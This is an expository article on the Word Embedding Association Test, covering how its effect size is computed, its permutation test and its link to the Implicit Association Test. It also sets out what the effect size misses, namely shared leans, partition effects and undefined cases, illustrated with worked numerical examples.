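# What the WEAT effect size detects and misses in word embeddings

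## How the Word Embedding Association Test works

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical method for measuring whether a language model's representations of words associate two groups of words unequally with two opposed attributes. A researcher can use it to check, for instance, whether a model places the names of sciences closer to male words than it places the names of arts. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, introduced the test in the journal *Science* in 2017. They applied it to word vectors learned from web text by a standard machine-learning method and reproduced every human stereotype they looked for.

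WEAT is still widely used. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, list tests derived from it for sentences, images, speech and generated video, and applications to clinical notes, court proceedings and 200 years of stereotypes about social groups. WEAT's main output is a single number, the effect size d.

### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program derives these vectors from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors distributed by the developers of GloVe, an embedding method. These vectors came from a web crawl containing 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). Each of the 2.2 million distinct tokens has a vector of 300 numbers, which GloVe derives from counts of the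 words that occur near it, within a ten-word window.

GloVe gives each word one fixed vector. Later models such as BERT compute a new vector for a word from each sentence it appears in, so running WEAT on them first requires choosing one vector per word. Ono and colleagues, for example, collect up to 20 sentences containing the word and combine the results.

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

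cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

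A single cosine similarity between two words is weak evidence. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note that similarities between embeddings have no intuitive interpretation. Finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman" would suggest a gender stereotype, they write, but would be far from proving one. Comparisons between pairs of words are also noisy because many words have several meanings. To address these problems, they represented each concept with a small set of words and averaged the similarities.

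### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT needs four lists of words. The target sets X and Y, which are the same size, contain the words being tested, such as two groups of occupations. The attribute sets A and B contain the words that the target words are compared with, such as male and female terms. The analyst chooses all four lists and so decides the partition, or how the target words are divided between X and Y.

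The first step is to give every target word w a word score, its mean cosine similarity to the words in A minus its mean cosine similarity to the words in B:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to A, a negative score that it lies closer to B, and zero that it is equally close to both. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

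d = (mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y) / (standard deviation of s(w) over X and Y together)

The numerator is the gap between the two groups' average scores. The denominator is the standard deviation of the scores of all target words in both groups, which measures how far they typically lie from their overall average. So d is the gap measured in standard deviations. A positive d means that the words in X lean further towards A, on average, than the words in Y do.

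To illustrate the arithmetic, let X = {engineer, carpenter}, Y = {nurse, librarian}, A = {he, man} and B = {she, woman}, and suppose an embedding gives the following invented cosines.

| Target word | he | man | she | woman | Mean with A | Mean with B | Word score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| engineer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| carpenter | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
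| nurse | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| librarian | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

The mean score is 0.08 in X and −0.08 in Y, so the difference is 0.16. The four scores average zero, so the squared deviations are the squares of the scores: 0.0196, 0.0004, 0.0196 and 0.0004. Their mean is 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.10 and d = 0.16/0.10 = 1.6.

The published formula's denominator is written only as "std-dev", which is commonly computed in two ways. The calculation above divides the sum of squares by the number of words. Dividing by one less than that number, as some statistical software does by default, gives a standard deviation of about 0.115 and a d of 1.39. The choice makes little difference when the word lists are long. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that d cannot exceed 2, which is the limit when the sum of squares is divided by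 the number of words.

The gap in this example might still be an accident of how the analyst divided the target words between X and Y. WEAT checks for this with a permutation test. The test statistic is the sum of the word scores in X minus the sum of the word scores in Y, here 0.16 − (−0.16) = 0.32. The analyst recomputes it for every possible split of the pooled target words into two equal halves. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger statistic than the original.

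Four words allow six such regroupings, and the statistic comes out at 0.32, 0.24, 0, 0, −0.24 and −0.32. None of these exceeds the observed 0.32, so the formula, taken literally, gives p = 0. It is more cautious to count the observed grouping as one of the six, which gives p = 1/6, or about 0.17. An effect size of 1.6 can fall well short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold because four words allow too few regroupings. Six words per set allow 924, and eight per set allow 12,870.

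In the text of the original paper, Caliskan and colleagues describe a random permutation of the attribute words, but their formula regroups the target words. Later researchers, including Ono and colleagues, adopted the formula.

### The Implicit Association Test

WEAT adapts a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. Participants use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as possible. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) describes a seven-block version about the 2000 US presidential election. Participants first practise sorting images of George Bush from images of Al Gore, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. They then complete 60 trials that alternate between the two tasks, using the left key for pleasant words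 and Bush and the right key for unpleasant words and Gore. After practising with the candidates' keys swapped, they complete 60 more trials in which pleasant words share a key with Gore. On the standard interpretation, someone who responds faster when pleasant words share a key with Bush than when they share one with Gore has a stronger association between Bush and pleasantness.

WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of response speed. Its target sets correspond to the candidates, and its attribute sets correspond to the pleasant and unpleasant words.

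The WEAT's scoring also resembles the IAT's. The 2003 paper replaced the IAT's original scoring method with a measure called D, which divides the difference between the mean response times of the two pairings by the standard deviation of all the response times in both. This corrects for the tendency of slow respondents to show larger raw differences, whatever their associations. When Greenwald and colleagues compared strong supporters of either candidate, the average raw effect among the slowest respondents was almost six times that among the fastest. With D, the ratio fell to 1.42.

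They distinguished D from Cohen's d, the standard effect size in psychology. Cohen's d divides by a standard deviation computed within each condition and then pooled, whereas D divides by one computed over the responses from both conditions together. WEAT's effect size is written with a lower-case d, but its denominator is also computed over both groups together, so in form it is closer to D. The labels usually attached to it therefore need care. Ono and colleagues give the conventional reading, in which 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but those conventions are for Cohen's d.

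The IAT and WEAT both measure relative associations. Greenwald and colleagues explain that "implicit preference" is shorthand for a stronger association of one target with positive words, a weaker association of that target with negative words, or both. Psychologists have also disputed what a zero score means. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (2021), Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues report that Hart Blanton and co-authors put the true point of no racial preference about half a standard deviation above the IAT's zero. Defenders of the zero point rely on a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 9,808 respondents, whose results are consistent with zero meaning no preference. WEAT needs its own argument for what its zero means, because evidence from people's response times can't establish what a zero means for word vectors.

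An IAT study measures many people and can measure each of them more than once. WEAT measures a single embedding, which a program builds from the writing of many people, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say they cannot observe variation between subjects or between trials. The "subjects" in WEAT are words, so its p-value applies to the grouping of a particular list of words, and its effect sizes are not on the same scale as those of the IAT.

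### The ten tests of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, which protected them from the suspicion of having picked words to get the results they wanted. The table lists their ten tests with the results on the 2017 paper's GloVe vectors. In every row, the first target set is paired with the first attribute set, and the p-values are rounded up.

| Target sets X and Y | Attribute sets A and B | Words in each target set | Words in each attribute set | d | p |
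| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
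| Male names, female names | Career, family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

The tests with flowers and musical instruments checked the method against associations that hardly anyone objects to, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. A method that failed to detect these would be of little use. In this literature, "bias" covers such harmless associations as well as prejudice.

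Eight of the ten tests correspond to an IAT. The other two use names from a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. These two tests use the same names but different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and d was 1.50 for one and 1.28 for the other, so the choice of attribute words affects d somewhat.

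Every WEAT effect size in the table is above 1, which is large by the conventional labels. The effects are in the same direction as the human IAT results throughout, but their sizes do not track each other, and Caliskan and colleagues never suggested that they should. For flowers and insects, the IAT gave 1.35 and WEAT gave 1.50. For names with career and family words, the figures were 0.72 and 1.81. For young and old names, the IAT figure was higher, at 1.42 against 1.21.

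The table also supports a warning in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) that a large effect size does not guarantee high statistical significance. The test with 32 names per set and the one with six diseases per set have almost the same d, 1.41 and 1.38, but their p-values differ by a factor of about a million.

In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues also tested words without dividing them into two groups. They computed a gender score for each of 50 occupations, much like s(w) but with its own divisor, and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. In both cases, the scores of individual words carry information about the world. The effect size d reduces such a list of scores to one contrast between two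 groups.

### Skew and stereotype

A list of word scores can show bias in two ways. For example, the words might be occupations, with male terms as A and female terms as B. If the occupations lean towards the male terms on average, the list has a skew. If they differ in which way or how far they lean, the list has a stereotype. The four invented scores above (0.14, 0.02, −0.14 and −0.02) differ but average zero, so they have a stereotype and no skew. Scores of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 would have a skew and almost no stereotype.

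The pair of terms comes from *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021), a study of how models choose pronouns. The researchers used WinoBias, a collection of sentences that each mention two people by occupation and then refer to one of them with a pronoun. In one sentence, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients. The researchers hid the pronoun and recorded whether the model assigned a higher probability to "he" or "she". The expected pronoun matches the occupation's majority gender in US labour statistics in the pro-stereotypical half of the collection, and is the opposite one in the anti-stereotypical half.

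They scored the answers with F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's "he" answers that are right with the share of true "he" cases that it finds (and likewise for "she"). Skew is the absolute difference between the F1 scores for male and female pronouns, averaged over the two halves of the collection. Stereotype is the absolute difference between the F1 scores on the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves, averaged over the two genders.

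De Vassimon Manela and colleagues illustrate the need for two measures with a classifier that assigns male pronouns to everyone. If each half contains as many male as female pronouns, it has a male F1 of 2/3 and a female F1 of 0 in both halves, so its skew is 0.67 and its stereotype is 0. A classifier that always chose the pronoun of an occupation's majority gender would have a stereotype of 1 and a skew of 0. Most of the real models they tested favoured male pronouns, and models with more skew tended to have less stereotype. They attribute the skew mainly to the training text, and cite a count in which only 15.5 per cent of English Wikipedia biographies are of women.

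Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, applied the distinction between skew and stereotype to cosines instead of pronouns. They first rescale the word scores to lie between −1 and 1, then take their mean as the skew and their standard deviation as the stereotype. Apart from the rescaling, this standard deviation is the denominator of d. The pronoun version measures a model's answers and the cosine version measures the arrangement of its vectors, so a model could have a skew in one sense but not the other. On the cosine version, WEAT tests for stereotype, and its effect size does not respond to skew.

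That limitation did little harm as long as researchers used WEAT to show that a bias existed. But as Schröder and colleagues observe, many have since used it to compare embeddings or to check whether a debiasing method (a procedure for removing bias from embeddings) has worked. The evidence that such a method worked is a low score, and de Vassimon Manela and colleagues caution that a negative result on a bias test does not show that a model is free of bias. We therefore need to know what must be true of the word scores when d is high, and how much bias, and of what kind, the embedding can still contain when d is close to zero.

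## Why the score registers group differences and ignores a shared lean

Adding the same amount to every word's score changes neither the gap between the two groups' means nor the standard deviation, so d stays the same. This means d measures the difference between the groups, but we can't tell from it whether the target words as a whole lean towards A, B or neither.

### Adding a constant to every word score

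Suppose that every target word moves towards A by the same amount c, so that each word score s(w) becomes s(w) + c. The mean score of X rises by c, and so does the mean score of Y. The gap stays the same:

(mean of s over X + c) − (mean of s over Y + c) = mean of s over X − mean of s over Y

The standard deviation also stays the same, because it depends on each word's distance from the overall mean, and the mean has risen by c along with every word's score. Since the numerator and denominator are both unchanged, d does not change.

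For example, if the two words in X score 0.06 and 0.04 and the two in Y score −0.04 and −0.06, the group means are 0.05 and −0.05, so the gap is 0.10. The mean squared deviation is 0.0026, the standard deviation is about 0.051, and d = 1.96, just short of the maximum of 2. The table shows the results after adding 0.20 to every score, and after subtracting 0.20 instead.

| Scores in X | Scores in Y | Mean of all four | Gap | Standard deviation | d |
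| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06, 0.04 | −0.04, −0.06 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 1.96 |
| 0.26, 0.24 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 1.96 |
| −0.14, −0.16 | −0.24, −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 1.96 |

With occupations as the target words, male terms as A and female terms as B, the effect size can be the same for three very different embeddings. In the first, two occupations lean male and two lean female. In the second, all four lean male, and in the third, all four lean female.

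The permutation test does not detect a shared lean either. Because X and Y are the same size, adding a constant c to every word's score adds the same total to both sums, and this cancels out of the test statistic. The same is true of every regrouping of the words, so the p-value stays the same.

Because of the shift, a positive d means only that X leans further towards A than Y does, or less far towards B. Schröder and colleagues write that a positive effect size confirms that words in X are stereotypical for A and words in Y for B, but this is true only of the first row. In the second row the Y words also lean towards A, and in the third the X words also lean towards B.

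This happens with real embeddings, including on one of the ten tests from 2017. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) divided the association test into three levels: the usual comparison between the two target groups, a separate effect size for each group, and the association of each group with each attribute. On the test with young and old people's names, they found that both groups of names lean towards the pleasant words, but the old names lean less far. The usual comparison gives d = 1.21, which is easy to misread as showing that the embedding associates old names with unpleasant words.

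Two target groups can also share a lean when the effect size is small. A career-and-family test on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space, gave d = 0.29 when run with a prompt. That is a small effect by the conventional labels, yet both target groups leaned towards career.

The geometry shows where a shared lean comes from. Scale all the vectors to length 1, and let g be the average of the A vectors minus the average of the B vectors. As Schröder and colleagues show, the word score is then the dot product of the word's vector with g. Each target word's vector can be split into two parts: m, the average of all the target vectors, and r, the word's own departure from that average. This gives

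s(w) = m · g + r · g

The first term is the same for every word and equals the mean word score, which is the skew. The second term varies from word to word and averages zero. Adding the same constant to every word's score doesn't change d, so d depends only on the second term. Any component that all the target words' vectors share, whatever its source, therefore drops out of the effect size.

### Three requirements for a bias score

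Whether this is a defect depends on what the bias score is for. Schröder and colleagues set out formal requirements for scores that researchers use to compare embeddings or evaluate debiasing. Under their strict definition, a word is biased if it is closer, on average, to one attribute set than to another, and a set of words is biased if it contains even one biased word. In their view, opposite leans that cancel out do not make a set fair, because each can still do harm. The definition applies only to words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and not to words like "aunt" and "uncle", whose meanings include gender.

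Every bias score has a value that stands for "no bias", which for d is zero. With two attribute sets, the requirements come down to three conditions on the word scores:

- A bias score is skew-sensitive if it differs from its "no bias" value whenever the mean word score is not zero.
- It is stereotype-sensitive if it differs from its "no bias" value whenever at least two target words have different word scores.
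- It is unbiased-trustworthy if it takes its "no bias" value when every word score is zero, and only then.

Under this definition, any difference between words' scores counts as a stereotype, even 0.10 versus 0.11. The words need not lean in opposite directions or fall into distinct groups. Two words in a real embedding will hardly ever have exactly equal scores, so almost any list of words contains a stereotype in this sense. The definition is useful for testing bias scores rather than embeddings. For embeddings, the degree matters, and Schröder and colleagues add that larger differences or more distinct groups make a stereotype stronger.

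An unbiased-trustworthy score must also be skew-sensitive and stereotype-sensitive. If a list has a skew, its mean word score is not zero, so at least one word has a nonzero score. If a list has a stereotype, two of its words have different scores, so at least one of them is nonzero. Either way, the list contains a biased word, so an unbiased-trustworthy score must differ from its "no bias" value.

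A bias score that is sensitive to both skew and stereotype never misses a bias, but it isn't necessarily trustworthy. If some word on the list is biased, either all the words have the same non-zero score, which is a skew, or their scores differ, which is a stereotype, and the bias score detects both. But it could still give a false alarm by differing from its "no bias" value when every word score is zero, and a trustworthy score must avoid that error too.

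If the effect size d is nonzero, the two groups have different mean scores, so at least one word has a nonzero score and is biased in this sense. However, d can miss bias, because it can be zero or undefined even when words are biased.

The individual word score does meet the requirement, since it is zero exactly when a word is equally close to A and B. The list of word scores shows a shared lean, but WEAT loses this information when it reduces the list to d.

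### How biased words can give a zero

Schröder and colleagues prove that d is not unbiased-trustworthy with an example in which X contains the words w₁ and w₂, and Y contains w₃ and w₄. Suppose w₁ has the same word score as w₃, and w₂ the same as w₄, but w₁ and w₂ have different scores. Then the sums for X and Y are equal, so the gap is zero. The standard deviation is above zero because the scores are not all the same. So d = 0, although at least two of the four words must be biased.

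They then show that such words can exist. Take a single attribute word on each side, such as "he" and "she", and scale all the vectors to length 1. The scores of w₁ and w₃ are equal exactly when

(he − she) · (w₁ − w₃) = 0

In other words, the line from one target word to the other must be at right angles to the line from "she" to "he". The two words can be far apart in every other respect. They give the example of an embedding in which "engineer" and "secretary" have the same relative similarity to "he" and "she".

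We can check this with three-dimensional vectors. Let he = (1, 0, 0) and she = (0, 1, 0), and let engineer = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and secretary = (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both occupations have a cosine of 0.8 with "he" and 0 with "she", so both have a word score of 0.8. They are not near-synonyms, since the cosine between them is only 0.28. Now put "engineer" in X and "secretary" in Y, and add a word with a score of zero to each. The scores are 0.8 and 0 in both sets, the standard deviation is 0.4, and d = 0/0.4 = 0. An analyst who expected "engineer" to lean male and "secretary" to lean female would correctly find no sign of that stereotype, but would be wrong to conclude that neither word has a gender lean, because both lean heavily towards "he".

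This proof matches words in pairs, but d = 0 whenever the two groups have the same mean score and the scores are not all identical. For example, scores of 0.5 and −0.1 in X and 0.3 and 0.1 in Y give both groups a mean of 0.2, so d = 0. With eight words in each set, the absence of bias requires all sixteen word scores to be zero, while d = 0 requires only that one equation hold, the equality of the two means. An exact zero is unlikely in practice, but values close to zero can arise in the same way.

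### The effect of the partition

WEAT can detect stereotypes only if the analyst divides the words suitably. Suppose "engineer" and "carpenter" each have a word score of 0.3, and "nurse" and "librarian" each have −0.3. If the first two words form X and the other two form Y, the gap between the group means is 0.6. The standard deviation across all four words is 0.3, so d = 2, the largest possible value.

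If X instead contains "engineer" and "nurse", and Y contains "carpenter" and "librarian", each set has one score of 0.3 and one of −0.3, so both means are zero and d = 0. The embedding, the four words and their scores are the same as before. The standard deviation is still 0.3 because it covers all the target words together, so only the difference between the two means has changed. Of the six ways to assign two of these words to X and two to Y, one gives d = 2, one gives −2 and four give 0.

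For this reason, Schröder and colleagues attach a condition to their theorem that d is stereotype-sensitive. Every word in X must lean further towards A than every word in Y, or every word in X must lean less far towards A than every word in Y. The proof rewrites the gap as an average over all pairs that take one word x from X and one word y from Y:

gap = mean of [s(x) − s(y)] over all pairs

Under the condition, these differences are either all positive or all negative. Their average cannot then be zero, and neither can d.

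The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With scores of 0.30 and 0.01 in X and 0.02 and −0.30 in Y, one X word scores below one Y word, but the group means are still far apart and d is about 1.39. Overlap between the groups prevents the score from detecting a stereotype only when the differences in one direction cancel, or nearly cancel, those in the other. The theorem's guarantee does not cover the many real word lists in which the groups overlap.

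In a table comparing six bias scores, Schröder and colleagues' 2021 paper gives WEAT an unqualified tick for stereotype-sensitivity. They put the tick in brackets in the 2022 revision. The 2021 table also marks whether each score is independent of how the analyst divides the target words. Only WEAT fails this criterion, because the other five scores treat the words as a single list.

If the word scores are not all equal, some division of the words always gives a non-zero d. For example, putting the top-scoring half in X gives X a higher mean than the other half. But an analyst who chose the groups this way would be forming and testing the hypothesis on the same scores. The permutation test would no longer be a fair check, because it would compare a split chosen for its large gap with splits not chosen that way. Caliskan and colleagues avoided this by taking their groups from earlier psychological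 studies.

Fixing the word groups in advance also has a drawback. Groups such as science words and arts words are defined by subject, and the words in each may vary widely in how they relate to gender. An effect size near zero would mean that the two groups have similar average leans, but it would not show whether "poetry" and "sculpture" differ sharply, because both are in the arts group.

### When every word has the same score

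If all the target words have the same score, the gap and the standard deviation are both zero, so d = 0/0, which is undefined. This happens, for example, when every target word is exactly as close to A as to B. An embedding that is perfectly fair to the target words, by the strict definition above, therefore has no effect size, whereas an unbiased-trustworthy score would have to be zero. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) call this "highly problematic" in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*.

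The same problem undermines an earlier proof by Schröder and colleagues that d is not skew-sensitive. They consider one word in X and one in Y with equal, nonzero scores. Both words lean the same way, so there is a skew but no stereotype, and they conclude that d = 0. But two equal scores have a standard deviation of zero, so d is undefined in this example, as they note in the main text of the same paper. The 2022 revision repeats the proof. The 2024 conference version keeps the remark about the undefined case but omits the theorem about skew.

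The theorem is nevertheless true, and the shift argument repairs the proof. Skew-sensitivity requires only that a skewed list not get a zero. A counterexample must therefore be a skewed list for which d exists and equals zero, which rules out the second row of the table above, where d is 1.96. Scores of 0.3 and −0.3 in both X and Y give d = 0. Adding 0.4 to each score changes them to 0.7 and 0.1 in both sets. All four words now lean towards A, with a mean of 0.4, but the standard deviation is still 0.3 and d is still 0. The example with "engineer" and "secretary" would work equally well.

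The shift argument also proves more than the theorem states. A score could fail the formal test for skew-sensitivity because of a few lists and still rise and fall with the skew on most others. The effect size doesn't vary with the skew on any list, because adding the same constant to every word's association score never changes it.

Defining d as 0 whenever all the scores are equal would remove the undefined case and make the original proof work, but a pure skew would then count as an absence of bias. A perfectly fair list and a list in which every word scores 0.4 would both get d = 0, which is right only for the fair list.

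The effect size d need not approach zero as the scores become more alike. Scores of 0.0006 and 0.0004 in X and −0.0004 and −0.0006 in Y are almost equal, yet d is 1.96, the same as when the scores were a hundred times larger. Regrouping them as 0.0006 and −0.0006 against 0.0004 and −0.0004 gives d = 0. However close the scores are to equal, d can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, depending on their pattern. Exact ties are rare in real embeddings, so d is seldom undefined, but words that are very nearly neutral do not reliably produce a low effect size.

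### The case for a purely relative test

A defender of WEAT can argue that these results are not faults, because its inventors designed it to test one stated contrast, and such a test should not respond to what both sides have in common. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026), a study of skin-tone bias in emoji embeddings and language models, states the null hypothesis that the two target sets do not differ in their relative association with the two attribute sets. A shared lean is consistent with that hypothesis, so it gives no reason to reject it.

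That study used WEAT but tested for a general lean with Relative Norm Distance, which measures whether a set of neutral words lies closer, on average, to one group of emojis than to another. A researcher interested in both group differences and a shared lean needs both measures.

Leaving the skew out also has an advantage. Interpreting a skew requires trusting the zero of the word score, which depends on the attribute words as well as the target words. If the pleasant words on a list happen to be closer than the unpleasant ones to names of every kind, all names will lean towards "pleasant", but this lean will not be evidence of attitudes to any group. The young and old names may be an example. In the formula for s(w) above, this effect is part of the shared term m · g, which the comparison between X and Y removes. Psychologists disagree about where the true zero of the IAT lies, but a misplaced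 zero for the word scores does not affect d if it shifts them all equally.

Because a lean shared by both groups of target words cancels out, the effect size can miss a meaningful skew, but it is also unaffected by a meaningless one. Which matters more depends on the words. For names and pleasantness, it is hard to say what a neutral score would be. For occupations and gender, equal closeness to male and female terms is a reasonable standard, and many users would want to know if every occupation in an embedding leaned male.

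Schröder and colleagues partly accept this defence, acknowledging that some uses of a bias score, such as the tests of Caliskan and colleagues, do not need to meet their requirements. In the 2024 paper, they say that WEAT can confirm the hypothesis that a certain stereotype exists but cannot prove that it does not.

The defence fails when researchers treat d as a measure of total bias. For example, *BhashaKritika* (2025), a study of synthetic training text for Indian languages, used WEAT to evaluate a million samples of Hindi text in each of several styles, such as textbooks and blog posts, with word lists for caste, gender, religion and other categories. The paper explains that a larger effect size indicates a stronger bias in the representation. That is a fair description of one contrast between two groups, provided the comparison of magnitudes is sound, but not of bias in general. Two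 styles could have the same effect size for gender even if one placed all the target words much closer to male terms than the other did.

The risk is greater in debiasing, where researchers hope for a low score. Suppose an embedding has scores of 0.26 and 0.24 in X and 0.16 and 0.14 in Y, as in the second row of the table. A debiasing method changes them to 0.26 and 0.14 in X and 0.24 and 0.16 in Y, and the effect size falls from 1.96 to 0. The researcher could correctly report that the two groups no longer differ on average. But the method has only redistributed the same four values among the words. Every word still leans towards A, and the mean word score, which does register skew, is still 0.20.

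## How spread within the groups sets the size of the score

Researchers often read the size of d as the severity of a bias. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), for example, treats a larger effect size as a sign of more severe stereotyping if the result is significant. Caliskan and colleagues described d more narrowly, as a normalized measure of how separated the two groups' scores are, and *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) also uses it as a measure of separation. Whether either reading is right depends on the effect of dividing the gap between the groups by the standard deviation, which can produce a low d from a wide gap or a d close to 2 from a tiny one.

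### The two parts of the standard deviation

Let Δ be the gap, and let W be the average of two variances: that of the word scores inside X and that of the word scores inside Y. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so √W is roughly how far a word lies from the mean of its own group.) When X and Y are the same size, the overall mean μ lies halfway between the two group means. The mean of X is then Δ/2 above μ, and an X word's distance from μ has two parts:

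s(x) − μ = [s(x) − mean of X] + Δ/2

Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms. Averaged over X, the squared bracket is the variance inside X. The squared second part is Δ²/4. The cross term averages zero, because deviations from a group's own mean cancel out. The same steps work for Y, with −Δ/2 in place of Δ/2. Averaging the results for X and Y gives the variance of all the target words:

overall variance = W + Δ²/4

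Hence

d = Δ / √(W + Δ²/4)

The gap appears in both the numerator and the denominator, while the within-group spread appears only in the denominator. In the example with engineer, carpenter, nurse and librarian, the gap was 0.16 and every word score was 0.06 from its group mean. So W is 0.0036 and Δ²/4 is 0.0064. Their sum is 0.01, which has a square root of 0.10, so d = 0.16/0.10 = 1.6, as before.

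The effect size is also twice a correlation. Label every X word 1 and every Y word −1. These labels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation r with the word scores is the average of label times score, which is Δ/2, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This is half of d:

d = 2r

The square of r is the share of the variance in word scores that group membership accounts for. A d of 1.6 means that r is 0.8 and the share is 64 per cent. Among the ten tests of 2017, the highest effect size was 1.81, for male and female names with career and family words, which gives a correlation of 0.91 and a share of 82 per cent. The lowest was 1.06, for mathematics and arts, which gives a correlation of 0.53 and a share of 28 per cent. So d measures how well a word's group predicts its score, and the prediction can be excellent even if the scores differ only in the third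 decimal place.

### Multiplying every score by the same number

If we multiply every word score by a positive constant k, the gap becomes kΔ. The variances become k² times as large, so the standard deviation becomes k times as large, and k cancels. Since adding a constant doesn't change d either, d depends only on how the scores are spaced relative to one another. (A negative k reverses the sign of d.)

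Such a constant could come from g, the average A vector minus the average B vector (with all vectors scaled to length 1). In their 2024 paper, Schröder and colleagues rewrite the word score, the dot product of the word's vector with g, as

s(w) = cos(w, g) × ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The gap has a similar form. As Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics* shows in the documentation of a software toolkit, WEAT's test statistic is proportional to the dot product of two directions, one running from Y to X and the other from B to A. Because ‖g‖ multiplies the gap and the standard deviation alike, it drops out of d. Only the direction of g matters.

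This makes d useful for comparing models whose attribute vectors are arranged differently. A word score can't exceed ‖g‖, so a score of 0.1 may be near the maximum in one model and far from it in another. Schröder and colleagues measured ‖g‖ in ten language models with 25 pairs of gender words and reported values from 0.198 to 5.206. The highest value can't be right for vectors of length 1, because the difference between two averages of such vectors has a length of at most 2. They presumably didn't scale the vectors to length 1. Their conclusion that word scores from different models have different limits still follows from the formula.

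However, d does not measure how large the word scores are. If the words in A and B mean almost the same thing, g may be very short and every word score close to zero, yet d can still be near 2. This also affects averages of d. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* computes an effect size for each hidden layer of BERT and reports the mean across layers, so a layer in which the word scores differ by thousandths counts as much as one in which they differ by tenths.

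### Why d lies between −2 and 2

Since W cannot be negative, the denominator in the formula for d is at least half the absolute value of the gap, so d lies between −2 and 2. It reaches one of these limits exactly when W = 0 and the gap is not zero, which means that all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share a different one.

Schröder and colleagues prove the same limits with a lemma that also covers groups of unequal size. Take any n numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and choose m of them. The lemma is that

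|sum of (xᵢ − μ)/σ over the chosen numbers| ≤ √(m(n − m))

Shifting or rescaling all the numbers does not change the left-hand side, so the proof can assume that μ = 0 and σ = 1. The n numbers then add up to 0 and their squares add up to n. The task is to make the total of the m chosen numbers as large as possible under those two constraints. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, an optimum requires constants λ₁ and λ₂ such that 2λ₁x + λ₂ equals 1 for every chosen number x and 0 for every other number. λ₁ cannot be zero, because λ₂ would then have to be both 1 and 0. All the chosen numbers must therefore be equal, and so must all the others. When half of the numbers are chosen (n = 2m), the constraints leave only the values 1 and −1, so the largest possible total is m, as the lemma requires.

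To apply this to WEAT, recall that the mean of X is Δ/2 above the overall mean. The effect size is therefore twice the average standardized score of the words in X:

d = (2/m) × sum of (s(x) − μ)/σ over X

The lemma keeps the sum between −m and m, so d lies between −2 and 2. After the proof, Schröder and colleagues add that d reaches these limits only if the words in Y have exactly the opposite score to the words in X. This condition is stricter than the lemma requires. For example, d is also 2 when both words in X score 0.5 and both words in Y score 0.3.

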